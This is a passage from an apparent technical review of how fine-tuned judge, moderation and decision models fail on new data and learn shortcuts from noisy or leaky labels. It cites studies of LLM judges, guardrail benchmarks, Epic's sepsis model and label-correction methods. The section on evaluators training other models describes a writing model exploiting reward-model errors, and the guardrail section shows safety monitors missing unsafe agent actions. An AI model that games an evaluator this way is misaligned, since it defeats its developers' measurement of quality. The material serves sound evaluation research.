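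JudgeLM's fall from 82.4% to 68.2% on PandaLM's test is weak evidence of poor transfer, because that test is harder for every judge. GPT-4 lost 8 points on it. JudgeLM also did about as well as PandaLM, which was trained for the purpose and scored 69.0%, and Auto-J did better. JudgeLM's result on dialogues is stronger evidence of poor transfer. All four judges had trained on single exchanges, and JudgeLM scored 48.7% on conversations with several turns, 18 points behind GPT-4.

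Prometheus's very low scores come largely from prompts that show it two answers at once. When Huang and colleagues had it grade each answer separately and then compared the grades, its score on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. JudgeLM and PandaLM also did poorly when switched from comparing pairs to grading single answers. Their grades had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the labels on Prometheus's test.

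The most worrying results come from pairs in which the wrong answer is more polished, for example because it is longer or more fluent. On four sets of such pairs, JudgeLM scored between 23% and 47%, and the other three judges also scored below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. Ties could explain some of the shortfall, because a judge that grades both answers can give them the same grade. But JudgeLM scored 62% on ordinary pairs from the same benchmark, so it was probably treating polish as a sign of quality. Huang and colleagues also trained a small encoder, which did slightly better, at 27% to 55%. They suggest that language models favour fluent text because the models are trained to generate it.

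A judge that has learned only one task should also ignore changes to the question. Auto-J's accuracy at detecting toxic messages was 87.4% when the prompt asked about toxicity and 87.7% when it used Auto-J's usual general question. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges had lost their general ability to follow instructions. But their results also show that a question about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy on a safety benchmark from 71.8% to 86.9%, so its answers still depended on the question at least some of the time.

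### Similar decisions from different architectures

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier" that has overfitted its training data. To support this, they trained three models on JudgeLM's labels: a 7-billion-parameter language model that writes its verdict, the same model with a classification layer, and an encoder about a twentieth of the size. All three had similar accuracy on JudgeLM's test, between 81.3% and 82.4%. They also agreed with each other more than with GPT-4, with an F1 of 83 to 85 between any two of them and 64 to 65 between each of them and GPT-4.

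The equal accuracy shows that this test doesn't require a model that can write. The overlap is harder to interpret. Three models that judged every case correctly would agree completely, whatever their architectures, so we can't tell from high agreement alone whether models have good judgment or share a shortcut.

Still, the models' F1 against the labels was only 68 to 72, so they agreed with each other more than with the labels they had learned from. They must have differed from the labels on many of the same pairs. A shared shortcut would produce this pattern, but so would random errors in the labels. If GPT-4 labels a certain kind of pair "A" 70% of the time, all three models will learn to answer "A" and will agree with each other on the 30% labelled "B".

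A better test would be to train one architecture on two sets of labels, such as JudgeLM's and PandaLM's, and compare the resulting models on the same cases. If they disagreed with each other much more than two architectures trained on the same labels do, the labels would be shaping the decisions. The comparison would also need two seeds for each model, because the seed alone can change many decisions. For now, the evidence that these judges are narrow comes from the dialogues, the polished answers and the change of format, and the overlap adds little.

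### Newer answers and unseen questions

In Huang and colleagues' comparisons, the source, the labeller and the difficulty often changed together. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) controlled these much better in a Salesforce study, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to the same question. Software labelled the answers by checking them against a known solution. The software can misread an answer in an unusual format, but reviewers' habits and lapses don't affect the labels, so label noise is a very unlikely explanation for the losses.

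The main experiments used olympiad-style mathematics problems. One set of answers came from older, weaker language models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems. A second set, for the same problems, came from newer, stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. Both answers in a pair came from the same model. A judge got credit only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score 25%. Unlike a decision model, the judges wrote an explanation before their verdict.

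The table shows results on problems that were absent from training, for the training recipe that generally scored highest.

| Judge | Older answers in training, older in test | Older in training, newer in test | Newer in training, newer in test | Newer in training, older in test | Untrained, older / newer in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 30.8 / 27.8 |
| Ministral, 8B | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 58.8 | 33.8 / 29.1 |
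| Mistral, 24B | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 68.5 | 40.8 / 38.0 |

Judges trained on older answers scored 3.2, 3.5 and 6.2 points lower on newer answers. The untrained models also scored lower on the newer answers, by 3.0, 4.7 and 2.7 points, so for the two smaller judges the newer answers may simply have been harder to assess. Singh and colleagues instead treat the trained judges' losses as a failure to keep up with newer models.

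Comparing two judges on the same test cases avoids this problem. On newer answers, judges trained on newer answers outperformed those trained on older ones by 4.0, 7.6 and 5.9 points. On older answers, the type of training data mattered less, and for Ministral the judge trained on newer answers did better. An organisation that can train only one judge should therefore probably use recent cases. However, the gain from using newer answers was only 0.3 to 2.0 points when judges were trained solely to imitate correct explanations, the method closest to ordinary fine-tuning.

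Most of what the judges learned transferred between older and newer answers. Training on older answers raised Llama's score on newer ones from 27.8% to 55.3%, compared with 59.3% for training on newer answers. Judges trained on one generation of answers and tested on the other got between 76% and 87% of the improvement they would have got from training on the generation they were tested on.

Singh and colleagues found that updating an old judge was less effective than training one from scratch, using a recipe that teaches a judge to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones. One further pass over newer answers raised the three judges' scores on newer answers by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while training from scratch on newer answers raised them by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. The update was much shorter than a full training run, which may explain some of the difference.

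New problems lowered the judges' scores more than new answers did. Singh and colleagues tested the judges on new answers to problems from the training set and on answers to unseen problems. Judges trained and tested on newer answers scored 5.9, 6.4 and 10.2 points lower on the unseen problems. The untrained models' scores differed by less than 1 point between the two sets, so the problems were about equally difficult. The judges may have memorised the solutions to familiar problems, which would let them recognise a correct answer without checking the reasoning.

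The losses were smaller on a second dataset of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where the two judges tested lost 3.3 and 4.5 points on unseen questions. A refund office could have the same problem if it splits its claims into training and test sets at random. Hundreds of claims about one faulty kettle would then appear in both sets, and a model that remembered the kettle would look better at judging damage than it is. Keeping all claims about a product in the same set would prevent this.

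### Training on one kind of question

Singh and colleagues' judges always answered the same question about a pair of answers, but a decision model has to handle whatever question the caller writes. Li and Wagle measured how fine-tuning on a few kinds of question affects performance on other kinds. All their training labels came from public datasets with human annotations.

The first training set had 95,461 rows. In about half, the task was to identify the purpose of a customer's or user's message, and the rest were multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The table shows how this and other training sets affected a 4-billion-parameter model. None of the sets included the bank queries or JevBench, so both tests used new sources. Identifying a message's purpose is the task in all the bank queries and in many rows of every training set, but in only about a tenth of JevBench's cases.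 The later training sets also covered other kinds of JevBench question, such as those with two options.

| Training data | Bank queries | JevBench | Long JevBench cases right, of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 81.4% | 21 |
| Message purposes and everyday situations, 95,461 rows | 76.7% | 74.9% | 17 |
| Message purposes and six reasoning datasets, 9,000 rows | 75.9% | 81.4% | 23 |
| The same with more short reasoning questions, 30,000 rows | 74.0% | 77.1% | 17 |
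| The 9,000 rows and 3,000 with long documents | 75.2% | 80.1% | 22 |
| The same 12,000 rows, trained with LoRA | 75.4% | 84.0% | – |

The first set improved accuracy on bank queries by 7.7 points and reduced it on JevBench by 6.5 points. Of the 231 JevBench cases, the model got 23 wrong that it had previously got right and corrected 8, a net increase of 15 errors. Its loss on held-out messages from one of the training sources fell from 0.65 to 0.001, so an in-distribution test would have shown only improvement.

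Li and Wagle traced the errors to gaps in the training data. The data contained no yes-or-no questions, and after training the model answered "yes" to 49 of JevBench's 74 such questions, up from 36, although "yes" was right for only 35. "None of these" was the right answer in only 250 training rows, and the model's average probability for options of that kind fell from 0.056 to 0.010. The model also relied more on misleading keywords, and its calibration error rose from 0.057 to 0.134. All of these problems can arise even when the training labels are correct. PayPal's judge had a more extreme version of the same problem, doing badly on an eight-way question after training on two yes-or-no ones.

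The content of the training set mattered more than its size. A more varied set with fewer than a tenth as many rows eliminated the loss on JevBench and kept nearly all the gain on bank queries. Adding more short reasoning questions then made the model worse again, especially on long documents, but adding rows with long documents mostly prevented this.

On the most varied set, LoRA did better on JevBench than full fine-tuning, gaining 10 cases and losing 1. Li and Wagle didn't train a LoRA version on the first set, so it isn't known whether LoRA would have prevented the original loss. They also penalised drift from the model's original output probabilities, including in the run that lost 6.5 points. With full fine-tuning on the most varied set, changing the penalty's weight, even to zero, moved JevBench accuracy by only 0.4 points. The penalty did clearly help the fully fine-tuned model stop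 after its answer. The model kept writing in 69 of 231 cases without the penalty, and in none with the penalty at full strength.

Each configuration had one seed, and Li and Wagle chose the later datasets partly by studying errors on JevBench. The recovery could therefore be smaller on another benchmark. The original loss doesn't have this selection problem, because they chose the first dataset before seeing those errors.

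### Moderation on other platforms and under other policies

Moderation models face new sources whenever a company adds a platform, and the reported losses vary widely. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) tested encoders that sort social-media posts into four mental-health categories. Their AUC was about 0.98 within their own dataset, but fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit and to about 0.60 on Twitter, not far above guessing. Moving the cut-off would not repair a fall in AUC. However, the categories were proxy labels, and some of the loss could come from a proxy for depression on one site capturing something else on another.

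*Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) found much smaller losses with a simple word-based classifier. The classifier was 72.3% accurate when trained on one collection of posts and tested on another from YouTube, and 68.0% accurate when the collections were swapped. Both scores were only slightly below those from training and testing on the same collection. Violent language may use similar words across platforms, or the two collections may have had more compatible labels.

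Fresh labels can help explain such differences. For *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026), annotators independently labelled 500 comments from each platform, and a third party settled disagreements. The researchers attributed nearly 60% of the inconsistencies they examined to the model's limitations and about 20% to labelling errors. A company that skipped this step would count some of its reviewers' mistakes as model errors.

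Unlike a change of platform, a change of policy can change the right answer. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label 62 pairs of images under five written policies. In each pair, an image editor had removed the harmful element from one copy. The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model under one policy at a time and tested it under all five.

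One model scored 100% under its training policy and 0 under the other four. The training policy counted every image as safe, so the model learned to answer "safe", as it would from any training set with a single label. Training on the strictest policy raised the F1 score for that policy from 70 to 84 and changed the scores for the other four by −7 to +4 points. With so few images, these changes are weak evidence that the training harmed performance under the other policies.

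Specialised training gave QwenGuard-7B, an image moderation model, a large advantage on the benchmark that came with its training data but almost none on another safety benchmark, and the model did clearly worse when the policy varied. It scored 84.6 on its own benchmark, 43.6 on the other and 32.8 across the five policies, while a Qwen model of the same size without that training scored 57.1, 41.7 and 48.7. Piao and colleagues also trained a model on the same data by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts. It scored 71.8, 62.4 and 45.6, so QwenGuard's poor transfer came partly from the training method and not only from the labels.

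A case's format can matter even more than the policy. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails, which are models that check what chatbots and AI agents read, write or do. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unsafe or prohibited behaviour.

| Guardrail | Specialised in | Records of agents' actions | PolicyGuard's own test | User-defined policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard, 4B | Policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
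| AgentDoG, 4B | Records of agents' actions | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Chat messages | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard, 0.6B | Several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

An F1 of 7 usually means that a model flags almost none of the unsafe cases. A lower cut-off might have helped if PolicyGuard ranked unsafe records above safe ones, but the F1 doesn't show whether it did. PolicyGuard's stated confidence also had a calibration error of 45 points on agents' records, compared with 15 on its own test. Every public guardrail in the comparison had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one of the three tests. An office that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would therefore need to recheck its confidence threshold for each new format.

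A model's confidence scores can help rank cases by how likely the model is to be right, even when the scores themselves are too high or too low. In Huang and colleagues' study, JudgeLM was right on 68% of PandaLM's test overall and on about 78% of the half where it was most confident.

To build UniGuard from Qwen3Guard, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 labelled safety cases from public datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations and agents' records, with their labels unchanged. Training on these versions, without the special loss functions the team also developed, raised the F1 on agents' records from 9.8 to 46.7. The original model had evidently already learned much of what it needed but couldn't apply it to an unfamiliar layout. A company could try this by exporting its old cases in several layouts.

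Another option is to give a general model the policy in writing. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared this with showing a model examples of past decisions. Both approaches outperformed platforms' current moderation systems, and the researchers judged written policies better suited to large platforms. They do not settle how well either approach handles policy changes. Written policies omit the unstated conventions that reviewers follow.

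### Label noise and new sources together

Fine-tuned models can transfer badly even when their training labels are clean, as the mathematics judges did. Wrong labels could make this worse, because they can reward a model for using clues that work only in the training queue. Models that do better on familiar cases usually also do better on unfamiliar ones. According to a summary in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025), Sanyal and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer, can reverse this relationship.

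The moderation flag from earlier shows how a reversal can happen. When reviewers copied the flag on half of the posts, a model that repeated it matched slightly more labels than one that judged every post correctly. Once the flagging software broke, however, the model that repeated the flag would do no better than guessing. An office that chose between the two models by their agreement with past reviewers would wrongly pick the one that repeats the flag.

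*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) reports that training methods designed to be robust to label noise improve a classifier's accuracy but do little to help it detect cases unlike its training data. This matters for an organisation that plans to send unusual cases to a person, because the classifier must first detect them.

These studies don't involve small decision models trained on review labels, so they show that the problem is possible but not how common it is in offices. Khan and Misri's versions of Laya, trained on clean and corrupted labels, would be a good starting point for measuring it. Testing them on real tickets from another company would show whether label noise harms performance more on a new source than on familiar cases.

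### When an evaluator's scores train another model

Companies also use evaluators to train models that write text, and this training changes the text the evaluator has to score. Suppose a support team trains a writing model to get high scores from an evaluator of draft replies. The evaluator learned from replies that the model wrote before this training. As training proceeds, the model produces more of whatever scores well, including kinds of reply that the evaluator has rarely seen and scores too highly.

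*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the shift mathematically. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the original model's probability of writing reply $y$, and $r(y)$ the evaluator's score. If training maximises the score with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model, the best possible new model has probabilities

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

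High-scoring replies therefore become exponentially more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. Suppose 1% of the original replies contain a needless apology, the evaluator gives these 1 point too many, and all replies would otherwise get the same score. With $\beta = 0.2$, each apologetic reply becomes $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely relative to the others, and their share rises from 1% to 60%. The evaluator's mistake would barely change its result on an in-distribution test, where it affects only one reply in a hundred.

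In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effects of optimising against an imperfect reward model. According to the summary of their work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this can eventually lower performance as judged by a better reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) adds that comparing average scores can miss the problem, because errors among the highest-scoring answers influence training most. One response is to keep retraining the reward model as the writing model changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new model's output, and got better results on summaries and chatbot answers.

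People can cause a similar shift without any training. If buyers learn that the refund model approves a certain kind of photograph, they will send more photographs of that kind, and an error that was rare in the training data will become common.

Random errors in an evaluator do much less harm than errors that a writing model can exploit. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs, using unit tests to decide which programs worked. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and the researchers reversed the test results for a random share of these groups. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the average final score by less than 0.01 from 0.890, although the confidence intervals allow losses of several hundredths.

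When a language model predicted the test results instead, training reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter evaluator but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The score was 0.900 with real tests and 0.487 before training. These were single runs, and the two evaluators differed in both the number and kind of errors they made, so the gap between them can't be attributed to exploitable errors alone.

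A simple calculation suggests why random reversals do so little harm. The training method rewards each program relative to the others in its group, and a reversal flips every comparison in the group. If this happens with probability $p$, the average training signal is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one, so at 20% it still points in the right direction, with 60% of its strength. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, which let the errors cancel out over time. Errors don't cancel out this way if an evaluator always approves the same kind of faulty program, because the writing model is rewarded for the same mistake every time.

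## Observation of hospital models that learned the workflow

Few companies publish studies of how their review models fail. Medicine has the best-documented cases of models that predicted from traces of people's work, because hospitals and universities study medical models and hospitals record the time of nearly every test and order. These models are image networks, regressions and decision trees, not language models, and their labels are mostly diagnoses or outcomes instead of review decisions. The cases are good evidence of how a model comes to depend on a workflow but poor evidence of how often this happens, because researchers probably look hardest at models they already suspect.

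### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They also tested the networks on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' written reports, read by curators for Indiana and by software for the other two sites. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a network ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without.

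| Training X-rays | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one site scored 0.055 and 0.085 lower on the other site's X-rays. They also scored lower on X-rays from Indiana, but these included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

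The network trained on both sites had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test, far higher than on either half of it, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. If we randomly pair an X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the combined test, the one with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH in roughly 73% of pairs. A model that recognises only the hospital ranks all of those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking X-rays by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861.

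A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token probably wouldn't have made the hospital much harder to identify, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

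Using data from only one hospital doesn't remove the risk either. Among Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, a network distinguished ward images from emergency department images without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

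The researchers also tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates encouraged the shortcut. Each training sample drew on 10,000 patients from each site, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both sites had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the combined test and 0.641 in Indiana. The rise on the combined test is strong evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The fall in Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

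Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate was partly due to how its reports were labelled. Its patients were probably sicker, but its labelling software also counted any report that mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. A company that pools decisions from a strict review team and a lenient one could create the same shortcut if anything in the case file reveals which team handled the case.

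A transfer test can't detect a shortcut that works everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube, so a network could learn to detect tubes and do well at every hospital. It would then miss the patients who most need the diagnosis, those in the emergency department who have no tube yet.

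### The hour of a blood test

The timing of clinical work can predict outcomes years later. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared models that predicted whether the hospital's records would show the patient alive three years later. Some models used the test's result. Others instead used its timing, meaning the hour, the weekday and the gap since the patient's previous test of the same kind. All the models included age, sex and race. Timing or results improved the predictions for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%).

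The white blood cell count is a good example. Of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 p.m. Doctors seldom order a blood test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. Whether the patient was staying in the hospital explained only part of this pattern.

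For 233 of the 272 tests, simply having the test ordered was associated with a difference in survival, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Most of these tests were associated with lower survival, but 22 were associated with higher survival, including cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

Like other metadata-only tests, this one doesn't show that a deployed model would use the shortcut. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple and looked at one kind of laboratory test at a time. Timing might add less to a model that already includes the patient's diagnoses and medicines.

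They also object to treating the timing as noise, because it reflects a doctor's experience and impressions, which often appear nowhere else in the record. An insurer forecasting deaths could reasonably use the hour of a test, but a doctor deciding whom to treat learns nothing from it, because the doctor already knows why the test happened at 4 a.m.

### How an order leaks a doctor's judgment

In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages organs. The model is a regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic took its training cases from billing records and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory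 work. The label resembled a review label because it recorded when clinicians recognised sepsis. The model's inputs also included antibiotics.

An imaginary patient shows how the leak works:

1. At 14:00 a doctor sees that the patient is confused and breathing fast, suspects sepsis, and orders antibiotics and blood cultures.
2. The orders enter the record immediately, before any results.
3. At 14:15 the model runs again. Patients with such orders often had sepsis in the training data, so the score jumps.
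4. At 14:55 a laboratory result completes the official definition of sepsis, and the record gives this as the time of onset.
5. An evaluator later finds a high score 40 minutes before onset and counts it as a successful early warning.

The score predicted the label, but it rose 15 minutes after the doctor had acted. Removing antibiotics from the inputs might not prevent this, because other signs of staff concern, such as more frequent checks by nurses, could remain.

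*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised alerts on 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 (7%) were flagged by the model and had not promptly been given antibiotics by clinicians. The lower AUC doesn't by itself prove a leak, since the hospital and the definition of sepsis both differed from those in Epic's evaluation.

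Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for the leak more directly, using 77,582 stays at the same medical centre. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the official definition. The researchers then restricted which scores they counted.

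| Scores that counted | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians showed any suspicion, the model did no better than guessing. Blood cultures had the largest effect. Counting only scores from before the culture order lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, while doing the same for fluids lowered it only to 0.61.

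Some of the fall occurs because earlier scores rely on less information and sepsis is harder to recognise at that stage. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall might have happened without the orders, leaving 0.06 that the leak could explain. This split is uncertain because nursing scores may themselves reflect a nurse's concern.

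### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, built from decision trees, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the range was 0.80 to 0.90. The old version's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits, and it fell more when only scores from before the first order were counted. A sepsis model can evidently make useful predictions before a doctor suspects sepsis. Yet in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original version, years after the first critical validation.

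The new figures may be too favourable, partly because of the labels. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis no clinician suspected counts as not having it. This problem is similar to selective labels. Clinicians also saw the new model's alerts, which could prompt them to order the culture and antibiotics that the label requires. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that this effect was small.

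Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the second problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They tested a locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. Its AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it didn't fall when they counted only scores from before culture or antibiotic orders. But this restriction could remove very little, because they had set the onset of Sepsis-3 at the culture or the antibiotics.

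The lactate test is more informative because it isn't part of that definition. Counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75. The new version's inputs still include medicines given and procedures, so some of the drop could come from a leak. But a second accuracy measure, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients tested, went up from 0.24 to 0.38, so the restriction probably left a sicker group, in which septic patients are harder to pick out. The AUC in this study clearly depends on the mix of patients. It was 0.92 for emergency visits that ended without admission and 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

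When a model produces a new score every 15 minutes, its results also depend on how evaluators use those scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the new version without local retraining at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). Its AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. When they assessed hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, its average AUC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every correct one. The first method ignores false alarms that a septic patient triggered long before onset, even though a nurse would still have had to deal with them.

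The official time of sepsis onset may itself be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. That is a small number of cases, and reading a summary is easier than working on a ward. Even so, a model could predict the Sepsis-3 onset several hours ahead without telling a clinician anything new.

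### The same leak in a refund queue

In the refund office, a reviewer who doubts a claim might ask the buyer for a second photograph. The request goes into the chat log, and the export includes the whole log. Suppose reviewers rejected 100 of 1,000 claims, and had asked for a second photograph in 80 of the rejected claims and 20 of the approved ones. A model that rejects every claim containing such a request would match the reviewers' decisions on 96% of claims, with a kappa of 0.78.

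But the office wants to run the model when a claim arrives, before a reviewer has asked for anything. It would then approve all 1,000 claims, and its kappa would fall to 0. An in-distribution test on finished cases can't reveal this, because the held-out logs also contain reviewers' requests.

It isn't known whether a small language model would depend on the request as heavily as Epic's regression seems to have depended on orders. Its earlier training might help it judge the buyer's account or notice subtler signs of doubt in the reviewer's messages. The office could find out by testing the model on each claim as it stood before a reviewer opened it. A lower score wouldn't prove a leak, because the model would also be losing the second photograph, which is real evidence. As in the sepsis study, the office would need to compare the drop with the drop for a model trained without any of the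 reviewers' actions.

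## Trials of remedies

An office that finds mistakes in its review labels can change the labels, the training loss, the model's input, how it tests the model or how it uses the answers. Random errors are easier to deal with because they average out over enough reviewers or rows. Systematic errors depend on something in the case or the queue, so collecting more labels in the same way repeats them. Most remedies that work against systematic errors use information from outside the queue.

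### More labels, or better ones

The obvious remedy, having several reviewers judge each case and taking a plain vote, gives careless and careful reviewers equal weight. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each reviewer's error rates and the right answers together, without an answer key. It starts from a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, then alternates between estimating the error rates and updating the answers until the estimates settle.

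Suppose the current estimates for the refund office are that 80% of claims are valid and that all three reviewers approve 95% of valid claims. Reviewer A also approves 10% of invalid claims, while B and C approve 60% of them. On one claim, A says "reject" and the other two say "approve". The first step computes the probability that the claim is valid:

$$\frac{0.8\times0.05\times0.95\times0.95}{0.8\times0.05\times0.95\times0.95+0.2\times0.9\times0.6\times0.6}=\frac{0.0361}{0.1009}\approx0.36$$

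The claim is probably invalid even though the majority approved it, because approvals from B and C are weak evidence. The second step updates the reviewers' error rates, counting this claim as 0.36 valid and 0.64 invalid. If the other claims add up to 20 invalid ones, of which B approved 12, B's estimated approval rate for invalid claims rises from 60% to 12.64/20.64, or 61%.

The method can correct for a systematic error such as one reviewer's leniency, as long as the others don't share it. It assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently among items with the same right answer, and that assumption fails when they all see the same screen. If three reviewers in the moderation example each copy the software's flag on half of the posts, a majority vote raises label accuracy from 92.5% to 96.4%. But where the flag is wrong, the share of wrong labels rises from 55% to 57%, and these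 posts now account for 81% of all wrong labels, up from 37%. Estimating each reviewer's error rate wouldn't help much here, since the three are equally accurate.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) used a cheaper kind of repeat labelling to build training data for a moderation model. A tool based on GPT-4 labelled each text under two wordings of the same policy. People checked only the texts whose two labels differed, then clarified the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. This method finds ambiguous wording and random labelling errors efficiently, but if the tool makes the same mistake under both wordings, nobody checks the text.

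### Finding the wrong labels

An office can also look for rows where a trained model gives the recorded label a low probability, and have someone check or delete them. Zhu (2025), in *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, measured how well this works with BERT. The AUC in the table is the chance that a wrongly labelled row has a higher loss than a correctly labelled one.

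| News texts | Source of the wrong labels | Wrong labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Injected at random | 70% | 0.957 |
| Yorùbá | Word lists | 33% | 0.766 |
| Hausa | Word lists | 50% | 0.652 |

Simple rules had assigned the topics of the Yorùbá and Hausa texts, for example by labelling a text "Africa" if it named an African country. BERT can learn such a rule from the text, so it fits the resulting mistakes about as easily as the correct labels. The search therefore works well for random errors but poorly for the systematic ones that an office most needs to find.

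Automatic deletion has the same weakness. Pan and colleagues proposed SelectiveRM, a training method for reward models that compares each label with the model's predictions for similar cases and leaves out a fixed share of the rows that fit worst. It would probably remove a single wrong approval among similar rejected claims but keep most of a thousand wrong approvals for cheap, undamaged goods, because those labels would be consistent with one another.

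A model that has never seen the office's labels may be better at detecting errors in them. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, compared Jev with GPT-6 on several public tests. A team member then re-judged the items that either model had apparently got wrong, without seeing the recorded labels or the models' answers. In one test, the models had to judge whether an answer agreed with the evidence supplied. Both models contradicted the recorded label on 26 of the re-judged items from that test, and the evidence didn't support the label on 24 of those.

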